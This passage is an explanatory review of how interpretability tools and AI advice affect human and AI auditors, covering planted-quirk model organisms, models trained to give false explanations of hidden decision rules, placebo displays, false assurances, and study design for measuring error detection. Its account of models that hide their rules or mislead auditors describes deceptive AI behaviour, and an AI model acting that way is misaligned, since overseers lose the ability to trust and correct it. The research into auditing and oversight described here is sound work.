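The way researchers plant a flaw can make it unrealistically easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into small language models. They adjusted the training so that different versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers, but activation oracles, steering and the logit lens still revealed the quirk far better in some versions than in others. Quirks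 mixed into a model's normal training were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards.

Training can also damage a model in ways that make its flaw harder to detect. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models with planted quirks and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool's success rate on models trained one way may therefore overstate or understate how well it would work on a deployed model.

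An audit may also credit a tool with revealing something that the auditor could have learned by simply asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 models that each used a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car with certain features. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, in some cases with the output of one tool, and then predicted further decisions.

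Asking the models to explain their decisions worked at least as well as any tool when the explanations were truthful. When explanations were false or missing, methods that measure how much each input influenced the decision, which are closely related to feature highlights, raised accuracy by three to five points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing (which maps chains of influence inside the network) gave no reliable benefit.

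### Predicting the effect of a change

Researchers can also get a known answer without planting a flaw. An explanation of a model's behaviour implies what the model would do if the supposed cause were absent, and researchers can test this by editing the prompt and running the model again.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this method on behaviour that arose naturally. For example, the language model Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

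An AI agent read the original conversation and a claim that some edit would change how often the behaviour occurred, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, the agent could also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Roughly half of the claims were false, so an agent that believed every claim would not do well. AuditBench has no such penalty for accepting a wrong explanation.

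None of the three tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3, they changed the area under the ROC curve by −0.012 to +0.004 across a range of settings, and every confidence interval included zero. Tests with agents from two other companies led to the same conclusion.

The tools' output sometimes led the agents to improve their predictions, but in other cases it left out the relevant information or misled them. The output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but it rarely connected them. For true claims, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

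Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tools do better in audits with planted flaws. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so it stands out. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the agent can already see.

They also questioned how much tools help in coming up with explanations. They gave older Claude models descriptions of four puzzling behaviours that natural language autoencoders had helped to explain, and asked the models to guess the causes. For every puzzle, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

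The test covers only tools that read activations, and nobody knows how well a perfect tool could do. Anyone with access to the model could also run the edit instead of predicting its effect. The harder cases are questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test.

### Real evidence and evidence from the wrong case

If researchers compare a real display only with no display, they cannot tell whether its effect comes from its information or its impressive appearance. They can separate the two by adding a placebo tool that looks much the same but carries no information about the case. An effect that both tools produce must come from their appearance, and the difference between their effects reflects the real display's information.

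Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, built such a placebo for an AI auditor, the small language model Qwen 2.5 7B. The auditor read 60 passages from AI laws and policies and wrote a report on each, citing evidence from a package. Some packages contained key sentences from the passage. Others contained internal evidence from a second small model as it processed the passage, including labels for active features, words from the logit lens and results of steering. In the placebo condition, the internal evidence came from a different passage without the auditor's knowledge.

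The auditor cited 10.13 pieces of evidence per report when the internal evidence was real and 9.65 when it belonged to the wrong case. It cited almost every feature label in both conditions (93.2% and 95.9%). A reader who judged care by the number of citations would have rated the two sets of reports about equally.

Five human reviewers provided a better check. They wrote reference answers from the passages alone, then scored the reports from 1 to 5.

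| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor scored almost a full point higher on correctness with real internal evidence than with the placebo, but no higher than with the key sentences. Part of the difference from the placebo probably arose because the placebo misled the auditor, so a study that compared only those two conditions would probably have overstated the tool's value. Researchers therefore also need a condition without the tool. The placebo's worst possible misuse score means little, because the placebo was evidence from another case, and citing such evidence is misuse by definition.

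The reviewers gave 39 of the 60 placebo reports at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. In these reports, the auditor had understood the passage but then supported its conclusions with irrelevant evidence. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak, so a manager who checked only the conclusions would have missed the problem.

Adding internal evidence to the key sentences made reports slightly more useful, but it also increased the number of items from three to about 23, so the extra material may explain the gain. Internal evidence also had little chance to help in this task, because the answer was always in the passage.

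Yoo did not test whether the irrelevant evidence would sway people, as random highlights did in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment.

### AI auditors that accept false assurances

A tool can mislead an auditor by raising a false alarm or by giving a false assurance. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) compared the two by asking language models whether pieces of code had security flaws. The code came in pairs, one version with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired, so the study measured false accusations as well as missed flaws.

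The auditors also saw notes from a tool that analyses code, not a model's internals. Some notes were true. Others were false reassurances that a flawed version contained the safety check it lacked, or false warnings that a repaired version lacked one. An auditor could refute either kind by reading the code. The table shows how often one auditor, a DeepSeek model, gave the correct verdict.

| Code | True notes | False notes |
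|---|---|---|
| Flawed (false notes are assurances) | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired (false notes are warnings) | 67% | 79% |

In a set with equal numbers of flawed and repaired versions, accuracy would be about 71% with either kind of note. But if the tool's notes were always false, the auditor would miss 36% of the flaws instead of 25%.

False warnings helped because they led the auditor to look for the safety check, which it usually found. An assurance gave it a reason to stop looking, as a finished argument may have done for human raters in the DeepMind study. The auditor disputed at least 80% of false warnings but only about 28% of false assurances. But when Liu and Gao asked it to check each note individually, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually tell that an assurance was false but often did not check.

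Accuracy can also hide deference if an auditor already calls nearly everything flawed, because a false warning cannot push it much further. Liu and Gao therefore measure how far false notes move verdicts towards what the notes claim:

assurance shift = share judged safe with false assurances − share judged safe with true notes

warning shift = share judged flawed with false warnings − share judged flawed with true notes

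The assurance shift measures the effect of notes that falsely assure the auditor that flawed code is sound, and the second shift measures the effect of notes that falsely report a flaw in repaired code. If an auditor follows both kinds of false note equally, the two shifts are the same. In a test on seven more models, the assurance shift was larger by 0.16 on average (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances significantly reduced the detection of flaws in four of the seven, by 13 to 19 points.

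The same danger could arise with tools that read a model's internals, although this study did not test them. A probe that finds no sign of deception gives an auditor the same kind of assurance as a note that the code contains a safety check.

Telling the auditor to be more careful did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate by 18 points on the code the researchers used to choose this wording. On new code, the gain was about eight points and could have been due to chance. Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. A first call to the model compared each note with the code, and the auditor then saw which notes the code contradicted. On new code with false assurances, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002). A second model's rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could have been due to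 chance.

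## Studies of professionals and pooled results

Most participants in the experiments described so far were recruited online, and they may judge AI outputs differently from professionals. Xu and colleagues compared lay people with primary care physicians by giving both groups AI advice on skin conditions, with explanations in several formats. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), lay people were more inclined to follow the advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting it when it was wrong.

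Expertise only partly protects evaluators from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists had no interpretability tool, so the study doesn't show whether one would help.

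### Fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real payments to an online retailer. A model gives each payment a risk score, and the analysts accept or decline the uncertain cases. They first worked from the transaction data alone, then with the score, and finally with the score and the six features that had affected it most. Three common methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter) selected these features.

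About half of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in practice. The last column of the table shows the analysts' calculated accuracy at the real rate if they had behaved the same way.

| Display | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Accuracy | Accuracy with 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 35.9% | 15.7% | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| Score added | 25.0% | 19.6% | 51.0% | 72.1% |
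| Score and LIME | 27.0% | 10.1% | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 25.6% | 12.7% | 56.5% | 78.1% |
| Score and SHAP | 31.1% | 12.0% | 59.7% | 79.5% |

The score made analysts about 25% faster but less accurate (p = 0.08, which met the study's 10% threshold for significance). Accuracy recovered somewhat with the explanations, but this could have been chance. In the experiment, analysts were most accurate when they saw only the data. At the real fraud rate, the same behaviour would have made all three explanations look better than the data alone, even though analysts caught less fraud with them.

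*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. With each display, the same three analysts reviewed 500 new payments, 15% of them fraudulent, and could pass doubtful ones to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two placebo tools, one that listed random features and one that listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

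Their main outcome was dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With the values they chose, approving a fraudulent payment costs 3.75 times as much as declining a legitimate payment of the same size.

| Display | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Accuracy | Dollar regret | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
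| Score added | 49.3% | 12.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score and random features | 38.7% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 29.9% | 9.5% | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

This time the score raised accuracy (p = 0.03), but dollar regret barely changed because analysts caught no more fraud. The explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correctness, and two of them slowed analysts by about 15 seconds per payment. Analysts still felt more confident with the real explanations than with the score alone.

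Analysts were most accurate with LIME, but they also lost the most money with it. These differences could be due to chance, but they illustrate how the display that gives the highest accuracy can also lead to the largest losses. Approving every payment would have been about 85% accurate, better than the analysts managed with any display.

Analysts caught 49.3% of the fraudulent payments with the score and about 39% with the real explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of three. The placebos produced a similar or larger fall, which suggests that the content of the explanations was not the cause. All the analysts saw the displays in the same order, so they may just have become more willing to approve payments as the experiment went on. The share of fraud caught is not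 an error detection rate, because the model gave a risk score rather than a verdict that could be wrong.

Jesus and colleagues reported no significant gain in accuracy from explanations over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless describe that earlier study as having found a significant gain from explanations, and call their own conclusion drastically different. The studies differ instead in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. Neither study shows that explanations improved decisions, and with only three analysts, neither can show whether others would behave the same way.

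### Data scientists

Data scientists use interpretability tools to look for faults in a model before releasing it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 of them examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each had one of two standard tools, which showed how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which caused the predictions to spike at that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed anything suspicious about the spike. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

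The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it or more likely to voice suspicions. About two thirds of all respondents leaned towards deployment. More experienced respondents were more cautious.

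The results of both studies show that people with technical training can take a nonsensical display at face value. Every participant had a tool, so it is unknown whether data scientists would have found more problems without one.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a model's bias, in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was about 73% without AI, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that the drop was 9.1 points when explanations accompanied those predictions.

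The two-point difference is small enough to be due to chance. The explanations did contain a clue to the bias, since they highlighted irrelevant features of the X-rays, such as low bone density in patients over 80. As in the apartment experiment, showing people the clue was not enough to make them reliably correct for the model's error.

A newer randomised study had more encouraging results, although its model was not deliberately biased. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The other groups each saw one type of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

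| Display | Model accuracy | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the text that came with the diagnosis was correct. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

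Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise its errors. The table doesn't support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They did better with the reasoning because they followed more of the right diagnoses, and GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, but it had no significant advantage on the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

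Radiologists appear to have been much worse at catching errors when GPT-4 gave them a list of five diagnoses. They may have assumed that the right diagnosis was on the list. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the wrong diagnoses on the lists may also have been more plausible.

### Doctors who could see the sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that gives sources for its answers. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the system's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer and could then change their own answer. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

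| Decisions | Correct alone | Correct with the system |
|---|---|---|
| System right (644) | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| System wrong (92) | 52.2% | 33.7% |
| All (736) | 70.8% | 82.6% |

Average accuracy rose by almost 12 points, but it fell by more than 18 points where the system was wrong. In 48 cases where the system was wrong, physicians started with the right answer, and they kept it in 31, for a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 64.6%. In another 44 cases, the physician's first answer and the system's answer were both wrong, and judging from the counts, no physician went on to reach the right answer.

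When physicians thought that no passage supported the system's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought at least one passage did. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without showing that the answer is correct. Sources helped people catch more errors in the Theta experiment, but physicians in this study may have treated a relevant source as proof.

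The study cannot show that the sources caused this harm. Physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. No group saw the answer without sources, so physicians may even have caught more errors with the sources than they would have without them. Chanda and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the sources separately.

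### Displays that helped with visual inspection

The best case for giving professionals a display comes from visual inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two randomised experiments, one with factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and one with radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays. Some participants saw only an AI system's score, while others also saw a heatmap of the image areas that influenced it. The heatmap improved performance in both experiments. This result fits the idea that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check, because a heatmap shows people where to look for the defect or lesion themselves.

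Saliency heatmaps don't always improve accuracy much, even on scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant.

The benefit may also depend on experience. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. In the mammogram study, less experienced radiologists were also the most easily misled by wrong advice. If a hospital gives a tool to its junior staff, they may therefore benefit more than experts would when the model is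 right, but also be misled more easily when it is wrong.

### What the pooled studies compare

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average effect. The meaning of that average depends on what each experiment compared.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, especially when the task was to make a decision. This comparison does not isolate the effect of an interpretability tool, because people working with a more accurate model can do worse than the model alone whether or not they have such a tool.

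Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, came closer to isolating the effect of explanations. People given AI predictions and explanations did better than people working alone, but adding explanations to the predictions made no detectable difference. According to *Explain To Decide*, the analysis covered 44 studies from only nine papers.

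Haag (2026), a newer and larger analysis, covers 4,589 participants and compares decisions made with explanations to unaided ones. This comparison combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the prediction it accompanies. The neurosurgeons, for example, were 6.0 points more accurate with the prediction and saliency map than without help, but 5.2 of those points came from the prediction.

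### Why an average effect on accuracy can hide missed errors

A meta-analysis that pools only accuracy cannot show whether people caught more errors, even if it isolates the effect of explanations. Different changes in correct acceptance and error detection can produce the same change in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a tool raises people's accuracy by two percentage points. The tool may have raised correct acceptance by one point and error detection by six, or it may have raised correct acceptance by five points and lowered error detection by ten.

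Pooling experiments with different error base rates makes this worse. Suppose a tool always raises the rate at which evaluators accept correct outputs by 10 percentage points and lowers the rate at which they detect errors by 20.

| Model accuracy in the experiment | Effect of the tool on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | −5 points |
| 67% | 0 |
| 80% | +4 points |
| 90% | +7 points |

Averaging the first three experiments with equal weight would give an effect close to zero, even though people missed far more errors with the tool in all three. Some of the inconsistency that these meta-analyses were meant to explain may therefore come from differences in how often the models were wrong.

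The same problem appears in real data. Written explanations raised accuracy in the experiments on car prices, Theta and the law school test, so a meta-analysis of accuracy would count all three as successes, even though error detection rose only in the law school experiment.

### What future pooling would need

To avoid this, researchers would need to publish how many right and wrong outputs people accepted and rejected with each display, and include a group that saw the same outputs without the display. Meta-analysts could then estimate the effects on correct acceptance and error detection together, as reviewers of medical tests do with sensitivity and specificity. Organisations could apply their own error rates, and the consequences of those errors, to the results.

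It would also help to know how often people make the same mistakes as the model when they can't see its output. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured this by generating AI suggestions for every case but hiding some of them. When the AI system was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases with the suggestion visible and in 19 of 47 with it hidden, a difference that was not significant. Without the hidden cases, a reader might blame the system for all 29 mistakes.

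Pooled data should also record which participant judged which case. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images, and the supposed AI was wrong on only three. Adding hundreds of participants would give a precise estimate of how people respond to those three mistakes, but not of how they would respond to other mistakes.

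## How to design a study that would expose a harmful tool

Suppose the accounting firm wants to test a new interpretability tool before giving it to all its reviewers. It has a set of tax questions whose answers experts settled without seeing the model's output, and it randomly assigns reviewers to different displays. The main outcome should be the error detection rate, because the firm employs reviewers to stop wrong answers. To find out whether the tool lowers that rate, the firm needs suitable groups to compare and far more wrong answers than most experiments contain.

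### The comparison arms

| Arm | What the reviewer sees | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | the question | that reviewers would have made the same mistakes without the model |
| Output only | the question and the model's answer | that the answer caused the change, not the tool |
| Real tool | the question, the answer and the tool | (this is the arm under test) |
| Placebo tool | the question, the answer and a lookalike display with no information about the case | that any display would have had the same effect |
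| Always accept | nothing, because the firm calculates the result | that accepting everything would have done as well |

Reviewers who work alone never see the model's answer, so they cannot reject it. The firm instead counts how often they avoid the mistake the model made on the same question. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) shows why a group working without the model matters. Participants searched pictures for a letter T among similar shapes, and some had help from a simulated model that drew a box around any T it detected. People without the model found about 74% of the Ts. People using the model found fewer than 70% of the Ts it failed to mark, however accurate it was overall.

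The placebo arm controls for the effect of expectations. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people performed better and responded faster when they believed a fake AI system was helping them, even when they had been told to expect poor performance from it. Questionnaires do not reliably distinguish a useful tool from a placebo. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones, but they scored significantly lower on puzzles after the empty ones.

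A placebo can pair each case with a display from another case, as Yoo did with policy reports. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a placebo control with language models that judged energy forecasts. Written explanations made the judges more confident but no more accurate. From the placebo results, the researchers concluded that the presence of text had raised confidence, regardless of its content.

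If a swap paired a question about inheritance tax with a display about car mileage, the reviewer would notice the mismatch and might check the answer more carefully than usual, which would spoil the comparison. The firm should swap displays between similar questions to which the model gave the same kind of answer, and match the displays for length and format. The firm still needs the output-only arm, because a placebo can itself mislead people, as Yoo's did.

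The always-accept policy needs no participants, but a firm has to know how often the model is wrong before adopting it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example where checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the firm would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. In general, the number of drafts to audit is about three divided by the error rate.

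### Separating deference to the tool from deference to the model

Most experiments vary only whether the model's output is right. Pafla and colleagues, for example, always gave explanations that supported the answer. They suggest that future studies pair bad explanations with right answers and good explanations with wrong ones. Without such pairs, an experimenter who sees people accept a wrong answer cannot tell whether they relied on the model or on the explanation.

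Suppose the firm's tool marks each answer as sound or doubtful. The table shows what three kinds of reviewer would do with each combination of answer and mark, along with invented results for real reviewers. In these invented results, real reviewers in the output-only arm accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

| Answer | Tool's mark | Follows the model | Follows the tool | Judges the case correctly | Share accepted by real reviewers |
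|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | sound | accepts | accepts | accepts | 95% |
| right | doubtful | accepts | rejects | accepts | 60% |
| wrong | doubtful | accepts | rejects | rejects | 30% |
| wrong | sound | accepts | accepts | rejects | 80% |

The reviewers in this example defer heavily to the tool. Changing its mark from "doubtful" to "sound" raises acceptance by 35 points for right answers and by 50 points for wrong ones. Reviewers still accept 30% of the wrong answers marked "doubtful". Some of that may be deference to the model, and the evaluator-alone arm would show how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway.

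The results also show what share of wrong answers the tool must flag to avoid reducing error detection. Reviewers catch 60% of wrong answers without the tool. With it, they catch 70% of those it marks as doubtful but only 20% of those it marks as sound. The tool therefore lowers error detection if it flags fewer than 80% of wrong answers (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60). A study in which the tool happened to flag nearly every error would not reveal this risk.

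The firm can look for cases where the real tool gives the wrong mark, or it can edit the marks. Real failures are more realistic, but they may come from harder questions. Editing the marks avoids that problem, although the firm must then weight the four combinations by how often they occur in practice.

Many tools give no clear verdict, so researchers have to vary whether the output is correct independently of whether the displayed information is correct. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, did this with an automated aid that recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. Sometimes the aid left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect but still recommended the right vehicle. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the aid's information was accurate. Accepting a right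 recommendation counted as a success only if they got both answers right, so people could not score by following the aid blindly.

Faulty displays can do harm that lasts beyond the task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate both when they worked with the AI system and when they later worked alone. The firm could test for this by giving every group a final batch of questions to answer without help.

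Reviewers also need a way to express doubt. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could use the AI system's verdict or choose to do more research. Those who chose research had to say whether they thought the system was wrong or they just needed more information. If the only options were "accept" and "reject", a researcher would count both answers as caught errors.

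### How many judgements the study needs

Only wrong outputs provide information about the error detection rate, so the number of wrong outputs determines how small a fall the study can detect. If detection is d₁ without the tool and d₂ with it, the number of judgements of wrong outputs needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂)] / (d₁ − d₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 60% to 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384 judgements of wrong answers in each arm, and a slightly more exact version gives just under 390. If 10% of the model's answers are wrong, reviewers in each arm have to make about 3,900 judgements in total to reach that number. If half are wrong, about 780 are enough. Detecting a fall half as large, from 60% to 55%,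 takes about four times as many judgements.

In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues planned for accuracy instead. They calculated that their 240 participants gave them 80% power to detect a 3.7-percentage-point difference in accuracy when they pooled pairs of groups. But each group made only 240 judgements of wrong verdicts. By the formula above, the smallest fall in error detection that a comparison of two groups could reliably detect was about 12 points, and the observed fall was 8.4.

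These figures assume that every judgement is independent. In practice one person's judgements resemble each other, because some reviewers are stricter than others. A standard correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong outputs each person judges and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. If each reviewer judges ten wrong answers and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The firm then needs about 740 judgements of wrong answers per arm, or roughly 75 reviewers. Each of them would have to work through 100 answers at a 10% error rate but only 20 at a 50% rate.

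Participants also tend to judge the same wrong answer similarly, because some mistakes are easy to spot and others fool nearly everyone. Mishra and colleagues found that the rate of correct decisions hardly varied between participants but varied a lot between car listings, though part of the variation between listings must reflect whether the model was right. The model's verdict was wrong for only 16 listings, so, as in the ear-infection study, adding participants would not have made up for the small number of mistakes.

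The firm should therefore use many different wrong answers and show the same ones in every arm, so that no group gets easier mistakes. Its analysis also has to allow for both kinds of clustering. *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, calculated one of its intervals by resampling whole clusters of related judgements instead of single judgements. For a design with both people and items, the safest way to choose a sample size is to simulate the study many times with plausible amounts of variation and count how often it detects the fall.

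### Why adding errors changes behaviour

Raising the share of wrong answers to 50% would cut the firm's costs by four fifths. Medical researchers often add rare cases to their test sets for the same reason. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, radiologists read a set with extra abnormal X-rays because only 0.8% of the original images showed badly placed breathing tubes and only 3.0% showed badly placed feeding tubes.

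The drawback is that people search differently when targets are common. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers show the same effect, so hiring professionals does not remove it.

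Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. A reviewer's targets are wrong answers, so a reviewer whose threshold rises in this way accepts answers too readily. The average shift may be exaggerated, since smaller studies reported larger shifts. Even so, a study in which errors are more common than at work will probably make reviewers look more vigilant than they would be there.

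When Matzen and colleagues raised a simulated model's accuracy from 50% to 95%, participants' overall accuracy rose, but participants became less likely to notice when the model had drawn a box around the wrong letter. They only had to look inside the box to catch the mistake. A later experiment with accuracies from 70% to 90% showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant.

A short gap between errors may also keep people alert. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but the difference is a reason to randomise the order of cases and avoid runs of errors.

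The rarity of errors can even change how displays compare. In the vehicle experiment, Gegoff and colleagues gave some participants a more detailed view of the aid's calculations. They rejected 76% of wrong recommendations when the aid was 65% reliable, but only 65% when it was 90% reliable. With the less detailed view, reliability made no clear difference, and participants rejected 67% of wrong recommendations from the more reliable aid. The extra detail may therefore have helped only when errors were common, although this interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

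Feedback and instructions also matter. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of feedback from the effect of how often targets actually appear. On a medical labelling platform, 290 people looked for cancerous blood cells in a main set of images, 20% of which contained one. They also saw practice images with feedback, mixed in with the main set, and either 20% or 50% of these were cancerous. When 20% of the practice images were cancerous, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the main set. When 50% were, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms, although the share of cancerous cells in the main set was the same.

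Lijo tested instructions on an AI reviewer that checked figures in financial briefs. When told that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. People may react less strongly, but the firm should give every study arm the same information about the model's error rate, and give feedback only if reviewers get it in their normal work.

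### Reweighting to the real error rate

Suppose half the answers in the firm's study are wrong, but only 10% are wrong in practice. The firm can take the two acceptance rates from the study and recalculate everything else using the 10% error rate.

| | Output only | With tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance rate | 80% | 92% |
| Error detection rate | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy in the study (50% wrong) | 70% | 71% |
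| Accuracy in practice (10% wrong) | 78% | 87.8% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted, in practice | 5.3% | 5.7% |

*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a study with equal numbers of malignant and benign cases, warns that measures such as the last one need adjustment before they are applied outside an enriched set. Its researchers told readers about the mix to avoid distorting their thresholds, but knowing this may also encourage readers to act as if half the cases in the clinic were malignant.

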